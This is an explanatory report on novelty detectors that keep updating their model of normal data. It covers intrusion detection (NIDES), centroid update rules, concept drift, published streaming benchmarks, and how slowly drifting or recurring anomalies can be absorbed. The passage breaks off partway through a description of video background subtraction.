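# Novelty detection with a continually updated model of normal data, and whether it absorbs drifting inputs

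## What is a novelty detector that keeps updating its model of normal?

A novelty detector learns from normal data only and flags inputs that do not fit. Operators use them to watch computer networks for intrusions, water supplies for contamination and industrial machines for signs of failure. Much of the literature calls the same task anomaly detection, and Kloft and Laskov (2010) treat the two names as synonyms in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*.

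Every novelty detector has a model of normal, which is a description of what normal data look like. The model may be a centre and a radius, a subspace, a neural network or a stored set of examples. The detector scores each new input by how unusual it is and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Some detectors learn their model once and keep it. Others keep updating it with the inputs they judge, because normal data change. For example, users take up new work, sensors age, and demand for water varies with the seasons. Updating keeps the detector current, but it can also change the model so that the detector accepts inputs it should flag, a failure called absorption.

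Whether a detector should flag an input depends on the input's source, which the detector cannot observe. *OML-AD* (Wette and Heinrichs, 2024) starts from Hawkins's 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation so far from the rest that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. That definition combines a different source with a visible deviation, but an input can have one without the other. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the normal data, while an in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source. The detector only measures an input's distance from its model of normal, which may be small for an OOD input and large for an unusual ID input.

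### The user profiles of early intrusion detection

Detectors that update their own model of normal go back at least to 1987, when Dorothy Denning proposed a general scheme for detecting computer intrusions. The system keeps a statistical profile of each user's past behaviour, compares each new audit record (a log entry for a single action, such as opening a file) with that profile, updates the profile and reports any mismatch.

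SRI International, an American research institute, built a system of this type called NIDES, the Next-Generation Intrusion-Detection Expert System. Javitz and Valdes (1994), in *The NIDES Statistical Component*, set out its workings in full. For each user NIDES kept a long-term profile covering months and a short-term one covering roughly the last few hundred audit records. It compared the two on many measures, among them the commands the user ran, the files the user opened and the processor time each action took. Every measure i gave a degree of abnormality S_i, and the overall score was the average of their squares:

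T² = (S_1² + S_2² + … + S_n²) / n

Once a day, usually around midnight, NIDES multiplied the old frequency tables by a decay factor and added the day's behaviour. Javitz and Valdes recommended a half-life of 30 days, so the tables lost about 2.3 per cent of their weight each night, and behaviour from three months back counted one eighth as much as today's. They required any statistical method in this field to update automatically, because a user's legitimate work changes constantly, a large installation might have 2,000 profiles, and no statistician would be on hand each night to adjust them.

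### Why model only the normal class?

A classifier, the obvious alternative, learns from labelled examples of every class and assigns each new input to one of them. Javitz and Valdes thought highly of classifiers and would probably have put one into NIDES if collections of real or simulated intrusions had been widely available. But they had too few examples of abuse, and they did not trust those few to cover the ways someone could compromise a system. Future intrusions also need not look like past ones. Analysts sometimes got round the shortage by using other users' ordinary behaviour in place of an intruder's. An earlier SRI prototype had shown that statistical methods could tell users apart quite easily, but Javitz and Valdes doubted that an intruder would behave like an honest employee.

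Suppose we knew the probability p(x) of an outcome x under normal use and its probability q(x) under abuse. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test would flag the outcomes with the highest ratio q(x)/p(x), up to the permitted rate of false alarms. A novelty detector works without q(x). It flags outcomes for which p(x) is small, so it catches abuse only when the abuse produces such outcomes.

A classifier and NIDES can disagree about the same event. Javitz and Valdes imagine an action that makes up 0.01 per cent of one user's behaviour and 0.0001 per cent of everyone else's. A classifier would treat the action as evidence that the account's owner is at the keyboard, since the owner is a hundred times more likely than other users to perform it. NIDES would count it towards an anomaly because it is rare for that user. NIDES can also miss real misuse, which matters more for this report. A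 user who routinely exploits a flaw in the operating system to gain full privileges would raise no alarm, because NIDES treats behaviour as normal if it resembles the user's record, and the method does not guarantee that the recorded behaviour was legitimate.

### The centroid detector

One could try to estimate p(x) everywhere. Kloft and Laskov point out that this takes a great deal of data when inputs have many dimensions, and that it answers a larger question than anyone asked, since the detector only has to decide whether a given point lies in a thinly populated region. The simplest method that addresses the smaller question is the centroid detector, which security researchers have used widely. It computes the mean c of the normal examples,

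c = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n) / n

and scores a new input x by its distance from that mean, ||x − c||. If the distance exceeds a radius r, the detector flags the input. The model of normal is then a ball with centre c and radius r. Normal data seldom fill a ball, but a mathematical device known as a kernel lets the same calculation run in a transformed space, and a ball in that space can correspond to a region of almost any shape in the original one.

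Suppose a detector monitors a pump's temperature and vibration, scaled so that a change of one unit is comparable in both. Its centre is (10, 4) and its radius is 3. A reading of (12, 5) differs from the centre by 2 and 1, so its score is √(4 + 1) ≈ 2.24 and the detector accepts it. A reading of (13, 6) scores √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.61, so the detector flags it.

More elaborate detectors follow the same outline but compute the score differently. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training data and scores an input by how far outside the boundary it falls. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which normal data vary most, and the score is the distance between an input and its closest approximation using only those directions. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on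 normal data, it reconstructs normal inputs well, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. A nearest-neighbour memory stores normal examples and scores an input by its distance to the closest one or few. For data that arrive in time order, Wette and Heinrichs use a forecasting model and score each observed value by its distance from the forecast.

### How the centre moves

Three update rules cover most of what designers do with a centroid. They differ in how long an input goes on influencing the centre.

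| Rule | Update | Weight of an input after k later ones | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing mean | c' = (1 − 1/n)c + x/n | 1/(n + k) | centre and count |
| Fixed window, oldest out | c' = c + (x − x_old)/n | 1/n, then 0 once it leaves the window | all n inputs |
| Exponentially weighted mean | c' = c + h(x − c) | h(1 − h)^k | centre only |

Suppose the pump's reading of (12, 5) is the tenth that the detector has seen. The growing mean gives it a weight of one tenth, so the new centre is 0.9 × (10, 4) + 0.1 × (12, 5) = (10.2, 4.1). A window of ten readings whose mean is also (10, 4) drops its oldest reading, say (9, 4), and its mean moves by a tenth of the difference between the new reading and the dropped one, to (10.3, 4.1). The exponentially weighted mean with h = 0.1 moves a tenth of the way towards the new reading, to (10.2, 4.1), the same as the growing mean.

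The three rules then diverge. The growing mean gives the next reading a weight of one eleventh and the ten-thousandth reading a weight of one ten-thousandth, so the centre has almost stopped moving by then. As Kloft and Laskov observe, a detector that never discounts old inputs adjusts poorly to legitimate change. The other two rules keep adapting at the same rate. In the exponentially weighted mean, this adaptation rate is the constant h, the weight that a new input gets in the update. A high rate means a short memory. At h = 0.1, an input loses half its influence after about seven more have arrived, compared with about 69 at h = 0.01.

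The windowed rule doesn't specify which old point to discard. Kloft and Laskov list the oldest, a random one, the one nearest to the new input, or the centre of mass. Discarding the nearest point moves the centre only slightly, because the new point is close to the one it replaces. Discarding the centre of mass turns the windowed rule into the exponentially weighted mean with h = 1/n, and the detector no longer needs to store the points. Javitz and Valdes chose exponential weights for NIDES partly because they reduce storage and computing time. They also saw no natural boundary between a user's past and present where a window could end, and they wanted old behaviour to fade gradually.

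In a neural network, the corresponding step is online gradient descent. After each input or batch, training adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that reduces its error, by an amount that the learning rate sets. The network has no explicit rule for forgetting, but Wette and Heinrichs note that it still forgets, because each adjustment overwrites or dilutes the effects of earlier ones. The learning rate plays the role of h, but no formula as simple as h(1 − h)^k gives the influence of one old input on the present model.

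### Which inputs the detector learns from

A detector with an ungated update learns from every input, while one with a gated update learns only from inputs that pass a test, which is usually whether the detector itself classified them as normal.

The pump example shows the risks of updating with and without a gate. Suppose a loose cable produces one reading at a distance of 40 from the centre. With h = 0.1, an ungated update moves the centre 4 units, which is more than the radius, so the detector then flags readings at the old centre. A gated detector rejects the stray reading. It updates only on inputs within r of the centre, so no update moves the centre by more than h × r, here 0.3. But suppose an engineer changes the pump's settings and its normal readings move to (14, 4). Their score is 4, so the gated detector keeps flagging them without updating until somebody intervenes. The ungated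 detector accepts the new readings after three updates.

Li, Malialis and Polycarpou (2023), in *Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection in Streaming Data with Incremental Learning and Concept Drift Adaptation*, use an ungated window. Their autoencoder retrains on the most recent inputs, regardless of how the detector classified them, each time new inputs have replaced a set share of the window. They assume that the window holds mostly normal inputs because abnormal ones are rare. This assumption was safe in their test streams, where 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of inputs were abnormal. It is much less safe when abnormal inputs come in a cluster or when somebody sends them on purpose.

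The threshold can also change separately from the model. After each retraining, Li and colleagues set it at a chosen percentile of the reconstruction errors in the window. At the 90th percentile, a tenth of the inputs in the window have errors above the threshold. If more than a tenth are abnormal, and abnormal inputs have the largest errors, the threshold falls among the abnormal errors and the detector starts accepting some abnormal inputs. Wette and Heinrichs describe other ways to update the threshold, using forecasting errors. One sets it at the mean error plus a chosen number of standard deviations. Another assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and picks the value that an ordinary error exceeds with a chosen probability α. At α = 0.01 and one reading a minute, this produces about 14 false alarms a day, so they also give a stricter version that limits the chance of any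 false alarm over a whole run of readings.

The pump's reading of (13, 6) can become acceptable if the centre moves towards it, or if the radius grows from 3 to 3.7 while the centre stays put. A designer who freezes the model but leaves the threshold adaptive prevents only the first.

### Kinds of drift

Drift is change over time in the distribution of the inputs. Researchers usually use the term "concept drift" and define it more broadly, as a change in the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y between two times. The broader definition includes cases where the inputs stay the same but their meaning changes, which a detector without labels cannot detect. For example, logins at three in the morning may be suspicious until the firm opens an office overseas, even though the log entries look the same before and after.

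Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026) classify drift by how the data distribution changes over time in *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*. Sudden drift replaces one distribution with another at once, as when a company installs new software. Gradual drift, which they call incremental, passes through intermediate stages, as when a sensor ages. Recurring drift returns to an earlier distribution, as network traffic does every morning.

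Each kind of drift favours a different adaptation rate. A high rate lets the model recover quickly from a sudden change, but the model loses what it learned last winter before winter returns. A low rate retains more but adapts slowly to change. Some designers therefore add a test for drift instead of relying on a constant rate. The 2023 method of Li and colleagues keeps a reference window and a window of recent inputs, and compares the autoencoder's errors on the two with the Mann–Whitney U test, a rank-based statistical test. If the discrepancy is mild, the system issues a warning, pauses ordinary training and starts storing recent inputs. If the discrepancy grows, the system raises an alarm, discards the old autoencoder, trains a new one on the stored inputs, and empties all its windows, including the reference window. The warning lapses if no alarm follows within a set time. This procedure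 responds to sudden drift far faster than a slow average would, but it builds the new model of normal from the inputs that least resembled the old one.

### Counting the errors

A detector's false positive rate is the share of normal inputs it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of abnormal inputs it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

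A false positive rate depends on what is counted. Javitz and Valdes defined the rate for NIDES as the share of a normal user's audit records that exceed the threshold, but they also mentioned the probability that the system flags a normal user at some point in an average day. They thought the daily figure better reflected the work that false leads would create for the security officer. They also warned that false alerts tend to outnumber true ones, since 99 per cent or more of the activity on a typical system is legitimate. If 100 of a day's 100,000 records are abnormal, a detector that catches 90 of them and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent also flags 999 normal records, so about one alert in twelve is real.

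Estimating the false negative rate requires abnormal examples, which are scarce. For NIDES, Javitz and Valdes simulated intruders by running one user's records through another user's profile and counting how many exceeded the threshold. This test measures how well the system tells legitimate users apart, which may differ from how well it detects real intruders.

To measure performance independently of the threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random abnormal input scores higher than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If three normal inputs score 1.0, 2.2 and 3.4 and two abnormal ones score 3.0 and 3.6, the abnormal input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay the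 same even when drift makes a detector less accurate. If every score rises by 2 as the pump ages, the AUROC is still 0.83, but a detector with a threshold of 3 now flags four of the five inputs.

### The dilemma

If the pump in the earlier example, with its centre at (10, 4), reports (12, 5) four times in a row, the detector accepts each reading. With h = 0.1, the centre moves to about (10.7, 4.3), and (13, 6), which first scored 3.61, now scores 2.84 and passes. The detector makes the same update whether the weather has turned warm, in which case the update spares the operator a string of false alarms, or a bearing is wearing out, in which case the detector has absorbed the fault.

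A detector that never updates makes more errors as normal inputs drift. Li and colleagues wrote in 2026 that detectors that assume a fixed distribution misclassify normal inputs once those inputs have drifted. If the pump's ordinary readings move away from the fixed centre by 0.05 a day, then after 60 days their average lies on the edge of the ball and the detector flags about half of them or more. An operator who gets that many false alarms will eventually switch the detector off.

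Updating exposes the detector to contamination, the presence of abnormal inputs, accidental or deliberate, in the data it learns from. Poisoning is deliberate contamination intended to change what the detector learns. A boiling-frog attack is poisoning in small steps, each of which the detector accepts as normal. Kloft and Laskov, who derived bounds on how far such an attacker can get, observe that the attacker only needs to be able to send new inputs and doesn't need access to the stored training data. A designer can guard against both accidental contamination and attacks by keeping a frozen reference, a trusted set of normal data or an earlier model that updates never change, but it goes out of date for the same reason a frozen detector does.

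Javitz and Valdes came close to this problem in 1994 but did not treat it as one. The short-term profile in NIDES could include activity from days or weeks earlier, and they had to explain why old abnormal behaviour would not distort it. They answered that activity from before the last nightly update was already part of the long-term profile and "will tend to be assessed as normal". That is desirable when an honest user has changed jobs. But if an intruder has sole use of an account and is as active each day as its owner was, then with a 30-day half-life he supplies about 15 per cent of the long-term profile after a week and half of it after a month.

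## How well do updated models flag unfamiliar inputs?

In most published tests, a detector that updates beats a frozen one once the normal data have changed. The gain varies widely, and some updates brought no improvement or did harm. Much of the evidence comes from two research groups that have each developed a series of such detectors over several years. A group in Cyprus, whose 2023 autoencoder the previous section described, retrains its networks on recent inputs. A group in Beijing and Singapore keeps a network trained on old data and adjusts it afresh for each unfamiliar input.

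### Retraining on recent inputs

Li and colleagues tested their 2023 autoencoder on four streams, each with one abrupt change. They first let it retrain without any test for drift. With a window of 100 inputs it recovered quickly after the change, while with 2,000 it recovered slowly but ended up more accurate. It did not fully regain its earlier performance with either window. They then added the drift test, which discards the network and trains a new one, and this improved the results on three of the four streams. The exception was a stream of handwritten zeros and ones in which the images shifted by 10 per cent. The old network was still useful after such a small change, so discarding it hurt performance.

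The group's 2026 detector, VAE++ESDD, replaces the single autoencoder with ten variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a probability distribution instead of a point, and a penalty during training keeps that distribution close to a standard normal one. Each network has its own window of the most recent inputs, usually 1,000 to 3,000, and retrains on the whole window, including flagged inputs, whenever that many new ones have arrived. It then sets its threshold to the mean loss in the window plus one standard deviation. The ensemble flags an input if any network does.

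Each network also runs the drift test from 2023, on windows of about 200 inputs. If all ten tests give a p-value below 0.001, the system replaces every network with a new one trained on the inputs stored since the first warning. In the cases that Li and colleagues plot in detail, the alarm came about ten inputs after the warning. The new networks therefore started with very few examples and needed two more rounds of retraining to regain their earlier performance.

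The table compares a network that never retrains, the ten networks with retraining only, and the full system with resets. Each score is the AUROC over the latest 1,000 inputs, averaged over the stream. Abnormal inputs make up about 18 per cent of the heartbeat stream and 1 per cent of every other stream.

| Stream | What changes | Frozen | Retrained | Retrained and reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | normal and abnormal swap, then swap back | 0.633 | 0.749 | 0.869 |
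| Sine | normal and abnormal swap | 0.514 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Circle | normal and abnormal swap | 0.467 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Vib (simulated vibration) | normal mean moves from 0 to 3 over 1,000 inputs | 0.557 | 0.746 | 0.760 |
| Fraud (card payments) | all features shrink to a tenth | 0.895 | 0.901 | 0.922 |
| MNIST-01 (digits) | images shift by 10% | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.828 |
| MNIST-23 (digits) | 0 and 1 give way to 2 and 3 | 0.731 | 0.843 | 0.863 |
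| MNIST-multi (digits) | images shift by 10% | 0.550 | 0.593 | 0.783 |
| Forest (land cover) | two more cover types become normal | 0.490 | 0.509 | 0.756 |
| Arrhy (heartbeats) | unknown | 0.629 | 0.634 | 0.759 |

Retraining alone barely helped on Fraud, Forest and the heartbeats. On Forest, nearly all of the gain came from the resets. On Vib, the only stream known to pass through intermediate stages, retraining added 0.189 and the resets only 0.014 more. This is as one would expect, since a sliding window can follow a gradual change but is slow to drop the data from before an abrupt one.

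The networks may matter less than the updating. Li and colleagues also applied the same retraining scheme to an isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the rest. The retrained forest beat the full ensemble on Sine (0.927), Fraud (0.925) and MNIST-23 (0.880).

The ensemble also raises many false alarms. It flags an input that exceeds any one of its ten networks' thresholds, and if losses followed a normal distribution, about 16 per cent of ordinary inputs would exceed a single network's threshold. On MNIST-01 the ensemble caught 92.5 per cent of the abnormal images but also flagged 33 per cent of the normal ones. At those rates, if 10 in every 1,000 images were abnormal, it would raise about 9 true alerts and 327 false ones, so about one alert in 36 would be real.

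### Adjusting the network for each input

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *METER*, started from a different premise. They assumed that historical data already contain the main patterns and that new data usually stray only slightly from them. If so, a detector can keep its old network and make small corrections. Their successor system, DyMETER, which Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) present in *Catching Every Ripple*, works in five steps:

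1. An autoencoder trains on historical data, which in the tests make up a fifth of the stream.
2. A small second network, the controller, learns to predict which inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the uncertainty should be high for inputs unlike the historical ones.
3. If the uncertainty is low, the autoencoder scores the input as it stands. If it is high, a third network uses the input to compute a change to the autoencoder's parameters, and the adjusted autoencoder does the reconstruction. A network that produces another network's parameters is called a hypernetwork.
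4. The threshold follows the scores of the last 64 inputs that the detector classified as normal, with a correction based on uncertain inputs that scored close to it.
5. If the uncertainty over recent inputs adds up to more than a set limit, or too much time has passed, the system retrains on recent data in the background.

METER lacks the fourth step and uses a fixed threshold. In both systems, the adjustment in step 3 applies to only one input, and the next input is processed starting from the same stored autoencoder. A sequence of slightly odd inputs therefore can't gradually shift the autoencoder between retrainings, as it can shift a moving centroid. But the hypernetwork is trained to make reconstruction errors small, and that objective doesn't prevent it from also reconstructing an unfamiliar abnormal input well.

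DyMETER's score makes a further allowance for unfamiliar inputs. With reconstruction error R, uncertainty U, a reference error r and a constant λ, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.6, the score is

A = R × exp(λU(r − R))

Suppose r = 1 and the threshold is 1.6. If U is zero, an input with an error of 2 scores 2, and the detector flags it. At U = 0.5, the same error gives a score of 2 × exp(−0.3) ≈ 1.48, and the detector does not flag it. The formula is meant to avoid flagging normal data in unfamiliar regions, but an OOD input may also combine a large error with high uncertainty. For a fixed U, the score starts to fall once R exceeds 1/(λU). With two classes, U cannot exceed about 0.69, so this happens only at errors above 2.4, which may never occur if the inputs are scaled to a narrow range.

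The threshold correction is also odd. It raises the threshold when uncertain inputs score below it, which can only let more inputs through unflagged, yet Zhu and colleagues describe it as protection against missed anomalies.

DyMETER was tested on 23 datasets. The most informative are four versions of INSECTS, a set of optical sensor readings of flying insects in which temperature changes the normal data. The table shows the AUROC of the best static detector (an isolation forest in all four cases), METER, DyMETER and the best other adaptive method.

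| Drift in INSECTS | Static | METER | DyMETER | Best other adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.679 | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.776 |
| Incremental | 0.632 | 0.795 | 0.814 | 0.786 |
| Incremental and gradual | 0.697 | 0.712 | 0.756 | 0.788 |
| Incremental and recurring | 0.593 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.743 |

Adaptation helped on all four, though METER gained only 0.015 on the third. Other ways of updating did much worse. MemStream, which continually updates a memory of stored examples, scored 0.753 under sudden drift but 0.348 under incremental drift. In the incremental case, it mostly scored abnormal inputs lower than normal ones, and the static forest did far better. Zhu and colleagues also built four streams from pictures of digits and clothes. On the two with gradual drift, DyMETER scored 0.886 and 0.728, below the 0.894 and 0.787 of ARCUS, a 2022 detector that maintains a pool of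 networks.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether retraining improves DyMETER beyond its per-input adjustments. They split the sudden-drift version of INSECTS into five consecutive parts. One copy of DyMETER trained on only the first part and then relied on per-input adjustments, while another also retrained on each later part. Retraining made almost no difference to the average AUROC, which was 0.795 without it and 0.796 with it. It helped on the second and third parts but hurt on the fourth and fifth. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's capacity may explain this, since a network with too little capacity fails to reconstruct normal inputs and one with too much reconstructs abnormal ones.

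METER performed poorly when other researchers tested it. Li and colleagues ran it on their ten streams, using the recommended settings and some tuning of their own, and its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.57 on eight of them. Some failure was likely because their streams include complete reversals of normal and abnormal, which violate METER's assumption that new data stay close to the old.

Some figures in their tables also contradict each other. They report recall (the share of abnormal inputs caught), specificity (the share of normal inputs accepted) and the G-mean (the square root of the product of the two). On Sea, METER has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its G-mean should be 0, but the table lists 0.580. On Forest, the ensemble's recall of 0.857 and specificity of 0.700 allow an average G-mean of at most 0.775, but the table lists 0.817. I would hesitate to rank the methods by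 G-mean, though the AUROCs don't depend on these figures.

### Networks that learn new classes

Researchers in continual learning study a related problem, which is how to train a classifier on new classes in stages without it forgetting the earlier ones. Such a classifier should also recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) tested more than 450 combinations of a continual-learning method and an out-of-distribution detector, using 15 continual-learning methods and 17 detectors.

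To limit forgetting, some of the learning methods store old examples and replay them during later training, some penalise changes to parameters that matter for old classes, and some add new parts to the network. The OOD detectors differ in when they act. Outlier exposure changes the training. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance measures, after training, how far an input's internal features lie from those of each known class. The simplest detectors use only the trained classifier's output, for instance by flagging an input when no class gets a high probability.

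Continual-learning and OOD-detection methods interact because further training changes the features that many OOD detectors rely on. If a detector stores the average features of each old class, those averages no longer match the network after the next training stage and have to be recomputed from whatever old examples remain. An earlier, smaller benchmark by Miao and colleagues found that OOD detection got worse as the classifier's accuracy on its known classes fell. Gupta and colleagues object that the benchmark used as many OOD inputs as familiar ones, a far higher share than a system would meet in practice. In their own tests, they confirmed that the choice of continual-learning method affects OOD detection in consistent ways.

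This benchmark has limited value for studying absorption because it doesn't test whether a detector that picks its own training data eventually starts treating an anomaly as normal. Every new class comes with labels, so someone has already decided what the network should learn. The tests measure whether that learning makes the detector worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### What the test streams reward

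On four of the ten streams in the 2026 ensemble study, a detector scores better if it accepts inputs it used to flag. Sea, Sine and Circle swap the two classes, and Forest moves two cover types from abnormal to normal. On Sea, points whose two coordinates sum to more than 7 are normal at first and abnormal after the change. A frozen detector must fail on these streams. An updating detector succeeds by learning the old abnormal region as normal, which differs from absorption only in how the test labels those inputs.

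In Sea, Sine and Circle, 99 per cent of the inputs are normal, so nearly all the inputs move to the other side of the boundary when the classes swap. Li and colleagues' drift test can detect this large change in distribution without labels. However, they describe the drift as a change in which inputs count as normal, with no change in how the inputs are distributed, and claim that their test can detect such cases.

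Most of the real datasets have artificial drift too. The researchers created it by dividing the payment features by ten, replacing some digits with others and moving two types of forest cover into the normal class. Only the heartbeat recordings drift naturally, but nobody knows when or how. Zhu and colleagues likewise list the drift as unknown in 15 of their 19 real datasets. INSECTS is better evidence, because its readings are real and its creators controlled the temperature.

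In the streams Li and colleagues constructed, only the normal data drift. In Vib, the mean of the normal readings rises from 0 to 3 over 1,000 inputs while the abnormal readings stay at 5. None of these streams contains a fault that begins among the normal readings and gradually moves away from them. Zhu and colleagues give no separate score for anomalies that develop slowly. Anomalies are also not always rare in their data, ranging from 0.17 per cent of one time series to 46.5 per cent of a network-intrusion dataset.

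The Cypriot group examined long-lasting anomalies in *Unsupervised Incremental Learning with Dual Concept Drift Detection for Identifying Anomalous Sequences* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2024). A leak in a water network, for example, can go on for weeks, and a long run of abnormal inputs looks much like drift. The group put runs of 50 to 200 abnormal inputs into six streams. The 2023 detector, now with a variational autoencoder, performed significantly worse when these runs were present. A frozen network did well on three of the six streams, but on the others it broke down after drift or after a run of anomalies.

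Their new detector, VAE4AS, trains only on inputs it classifies as normal. As with the pump whose settings changed, a large change can keep every normal input out of the training data. It can also keep them out of the drift test, so VAE4AS has a second test that compares the last 50 flagged inputs with stored examples of known anomalies. If the two sets are far apart, VAE4AS treats the flagged inputs as the new normal and trains a new network on them. In the experiment that compared the tests, the first test alone detected one of two drifts, the second alone detected neither, and together they detected both.

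The second test relies on anomalies resembling earlier ones. A new kind of fault would also lie far from the stored examples, and VAE4AS could learn it as normal after 50 flagged inputs, even if every flag was correct. The experiments also made the task easier by leaving up to 1,000 inputs free of anomalous runs after each drift, a pause that an operator can't count on.

### Labels and averages

All these detectors run without labels, but the researchers used labels to set them up. Li and colleagues tuned the ensemble's settings for each dataset, although many of the values came out the same. They also reported the best configuration they found for each rival, and identifying the best one requires knowing which inputs are abnormal. For VAE4AS, Li and colleagues used a validation set with 50 abnormal examples. Zhu and colleagues searched over ranges of values for two of DyMETER's internal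 thresholds, and they recommend narrower ranges when nothing is known about the data. An operator who starts with only normal data will probably get somewhat lower scores than the published ones.

A detector can have a high AUROC even when almost all of its alerts would be false. On a medical series with 0.36 per cent anomalies, an isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.850, but the area under its precision–recall curve was 0.012. This area is small when few flagged inputs are abnormal.

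Zhu and colleagues tested DyMETER without its threshold correction, and its AUROC on a supercomputer's logs fell from 0.906 to 0.864. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so either they measured the scores relative to the moving threshold or something else differed between the two versions.

Even when a stream contains slow anomalies, the AUROC can hide a detector's failure to flag them, because each kind of anomaly counts in proportion to its number. Suppose 95 per cent of the abnormal inputs are abrupt and the detector ranks them almost perfectly, at 0.99. The other 5 per cent come from slow faults that it has absorbed and ranks no better than chance, at 0.5. The overall AUROC is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.966. A detector that ranked the slow faults as well as the abrupt ones would score 0.99, and a reader would consider both detectors excellent. If the stream contained no slow faults,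 both would score 0.99.

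## How slowly must inputs drift to be absorbed?

A detector can absorb abnormal inputs even when nobody is attacking it. If the inputs drift slowly enough for the model of normal data to follow them, the detector may never raise an alarm. It may also flag inputs at first but reclassify them as normal after they keep recurring. In that case, absorption depends mainly on how often the inputs appear and how long they continue, rather than on how fast they drift.

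### The speed limit

Take a centroid detector in one dimension that uses the exponentially weighted mean, with adaptation rate h and radius r. Suppose the input equals the centre at step 0 and then rises by v at every step. Let e be the gap between the input and the centre when the detector scores the input. The update closes a share h of the gap, which leaves (1 − h)e, and the next input adds v:

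e' = v + (1 − h)e

The gap stops growing when the update removes as much as the drift adds, so he = v and e = v/h. Starting from zero, the gap after k steps is

e_k = (v/h)(1 − (1 − h)^k)

which approaches v/h from below. The detector therefore never flags anything if

v ≤ hr

An input can drift arbitrarily far from where it started and still be absorbed, as long as it moves no more than one radius in every 1/h steps.

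The table uses h = 0.01 and r = 3, so the limit is 0.03 per step. The frozen model keeps its centre at 0.

| Drift per step | Gap tends to | Frozen model flags from step | Updating model flags from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 301 | never |
| 0.02 | 2 | 151 | never |
| 0.03 | 3 | 101 | never |
| 0.04 | 4 | 76 | 138 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 31 | 36 |

After 1,000 steps at v = 0.02, the input has reached 20, the centre has reached 18, and the updating detector has flagged nothing. It would now flag an input of 0, which was normal at the start.

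At v = 0.04, the gap exceeds the radius at step 138, when the input is at 5.52 and the centre at about 2.52. A gated detector's centre stays there, and the detector keeps flagging every input even after the drift ends. An ungated detector's centre keeps following the input, and the gap approaches 4. If the drift stops after 1,000 steps, with the input at 40, each further update closes 1 per cent of the gap, and the ungated detector accepts the new level 29 steps later. By then it has warned the operator by flagging 891 inputs in a row.

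The ageing pump from the earlier example drifts by 0.05 a day. If its detector updates once a day with h = 0.1 and r = 3, the limit hr is 0.3 a day, so the centre trails the readings by 0.5, whether the cause is age or a failing bearing. A designer can try to set h so that hr is above the speed of harmless drift and below the speed at which any fault shifts the readings. No such h exists if the faults develop more slowly than the normal data change.

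### Noise, windows and moving thresholds

The calculation assumes that the inputs have no noise and that the whole stream drifts. If only part of the stream drifts, the rest keeps the centre from moving as much, so the drifting part cannot drift as far and still be absorbed.

Noise makes drift easier to detect. If the inputs are normally distributed around their drifting mean with standard deviation 1, about 0.27 per cent of them lie more than 3 from the centre when there is no drift. At v = 0.02, an ungated detector still trails the mean by 2 on average, so it flags any input more than 1 above the mean, which is about 16 per cent of inputs. A gated detector does worse at this speed because it discards the highest inputs, which would have moved its centre furthest. With these settings, the inputs it accepts can move the centre by at most about 0.0145 per step on average, roughly half the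 limit without noise. At v = 0.02 it therefore falls further behind until it flags nearly everything.

With a slower drift of v = 0.002, the gap is about 0.2 and the share of flagged inputs rises only from 0.27 to about 0.32 per cent, which few operators would notice. At this rate, the input takes 10,000 steps to reach 20, compared with 1,000 in the example without noise.

If the model is instead the mean of the last n inputs, it trails a steady drift by (n + 1)/2 steps, so the detector flags nothing if v ≤ 2r/(n + 1). A window of 199 inputs has the same limit as h = 0.01. A mean of all inputs so far has no such limit, because it falls further behind a steady drift at every step. If it starts with 100 inputs at 0 and the next ones drift at 0.02 per step, the detector begins flagging at step 231. It would also eventually flag legitimate drift, however slow.

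A threshold that adapts to recent scores raises the limit. Suppose the detector flags an input only if its score exceeds the recent average score by more than 3, and it updates that average with the same h of 0.01. When a drift begins, the score rises faster than its average. The difference after k steps is vk(1 − h)^(k − 1), which peaks at about 37v after 100 steps and then shrinks towards zero. The detector therefore flags nothing up to v ≈ 0.081, nearly three times the limit for a fixed radius. Once the average has caught up, the drift can speed up by about as much again without being flagged. Because the detector responds to how abruptly the drift speeds up, a drift that accelerates gently enough can reach any speed without being flagged.

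### When flagged inputs keep coming back

A gated detector needs some way to recover when it can no longer keep up with its inputs. A common solution is to reclassify flagged inputs as normal if enough of them recur. VAE4AS, the Cypriot group's 2024 detector, does this. Ungated detectors can also reclassify inputs.

Absorption by repetition, unlike slow drift, begins with alarms. The operator can recognise a fault after the first alarm, before the system reclassifies the inputs as normal. The inputs also don't need to change gradually, since the system can accept a group completely different from the old normal data if it recurs often enough.

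### How a parked car becomes background

Background subtraction is a standard way to find moving objects in video from a fixed camera. The system learns what each pixel normally looks like and flags pixels that don't match as foreground. The best-known version, from Stauffer and Grimson's *Adaptive background mixture models for real-time tracking* (1999), describes each pixel's recent colours with three to five normal distributions. Each has a mean, a variance and a weight that estimates its share of the recent data. Several distributions are necessary because one pixel may show a leaf at one moment and the sky at the next.

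For each new frame, the system updates every pixel in four steps:

1. It looks for a distribution whose mean lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the new colour.
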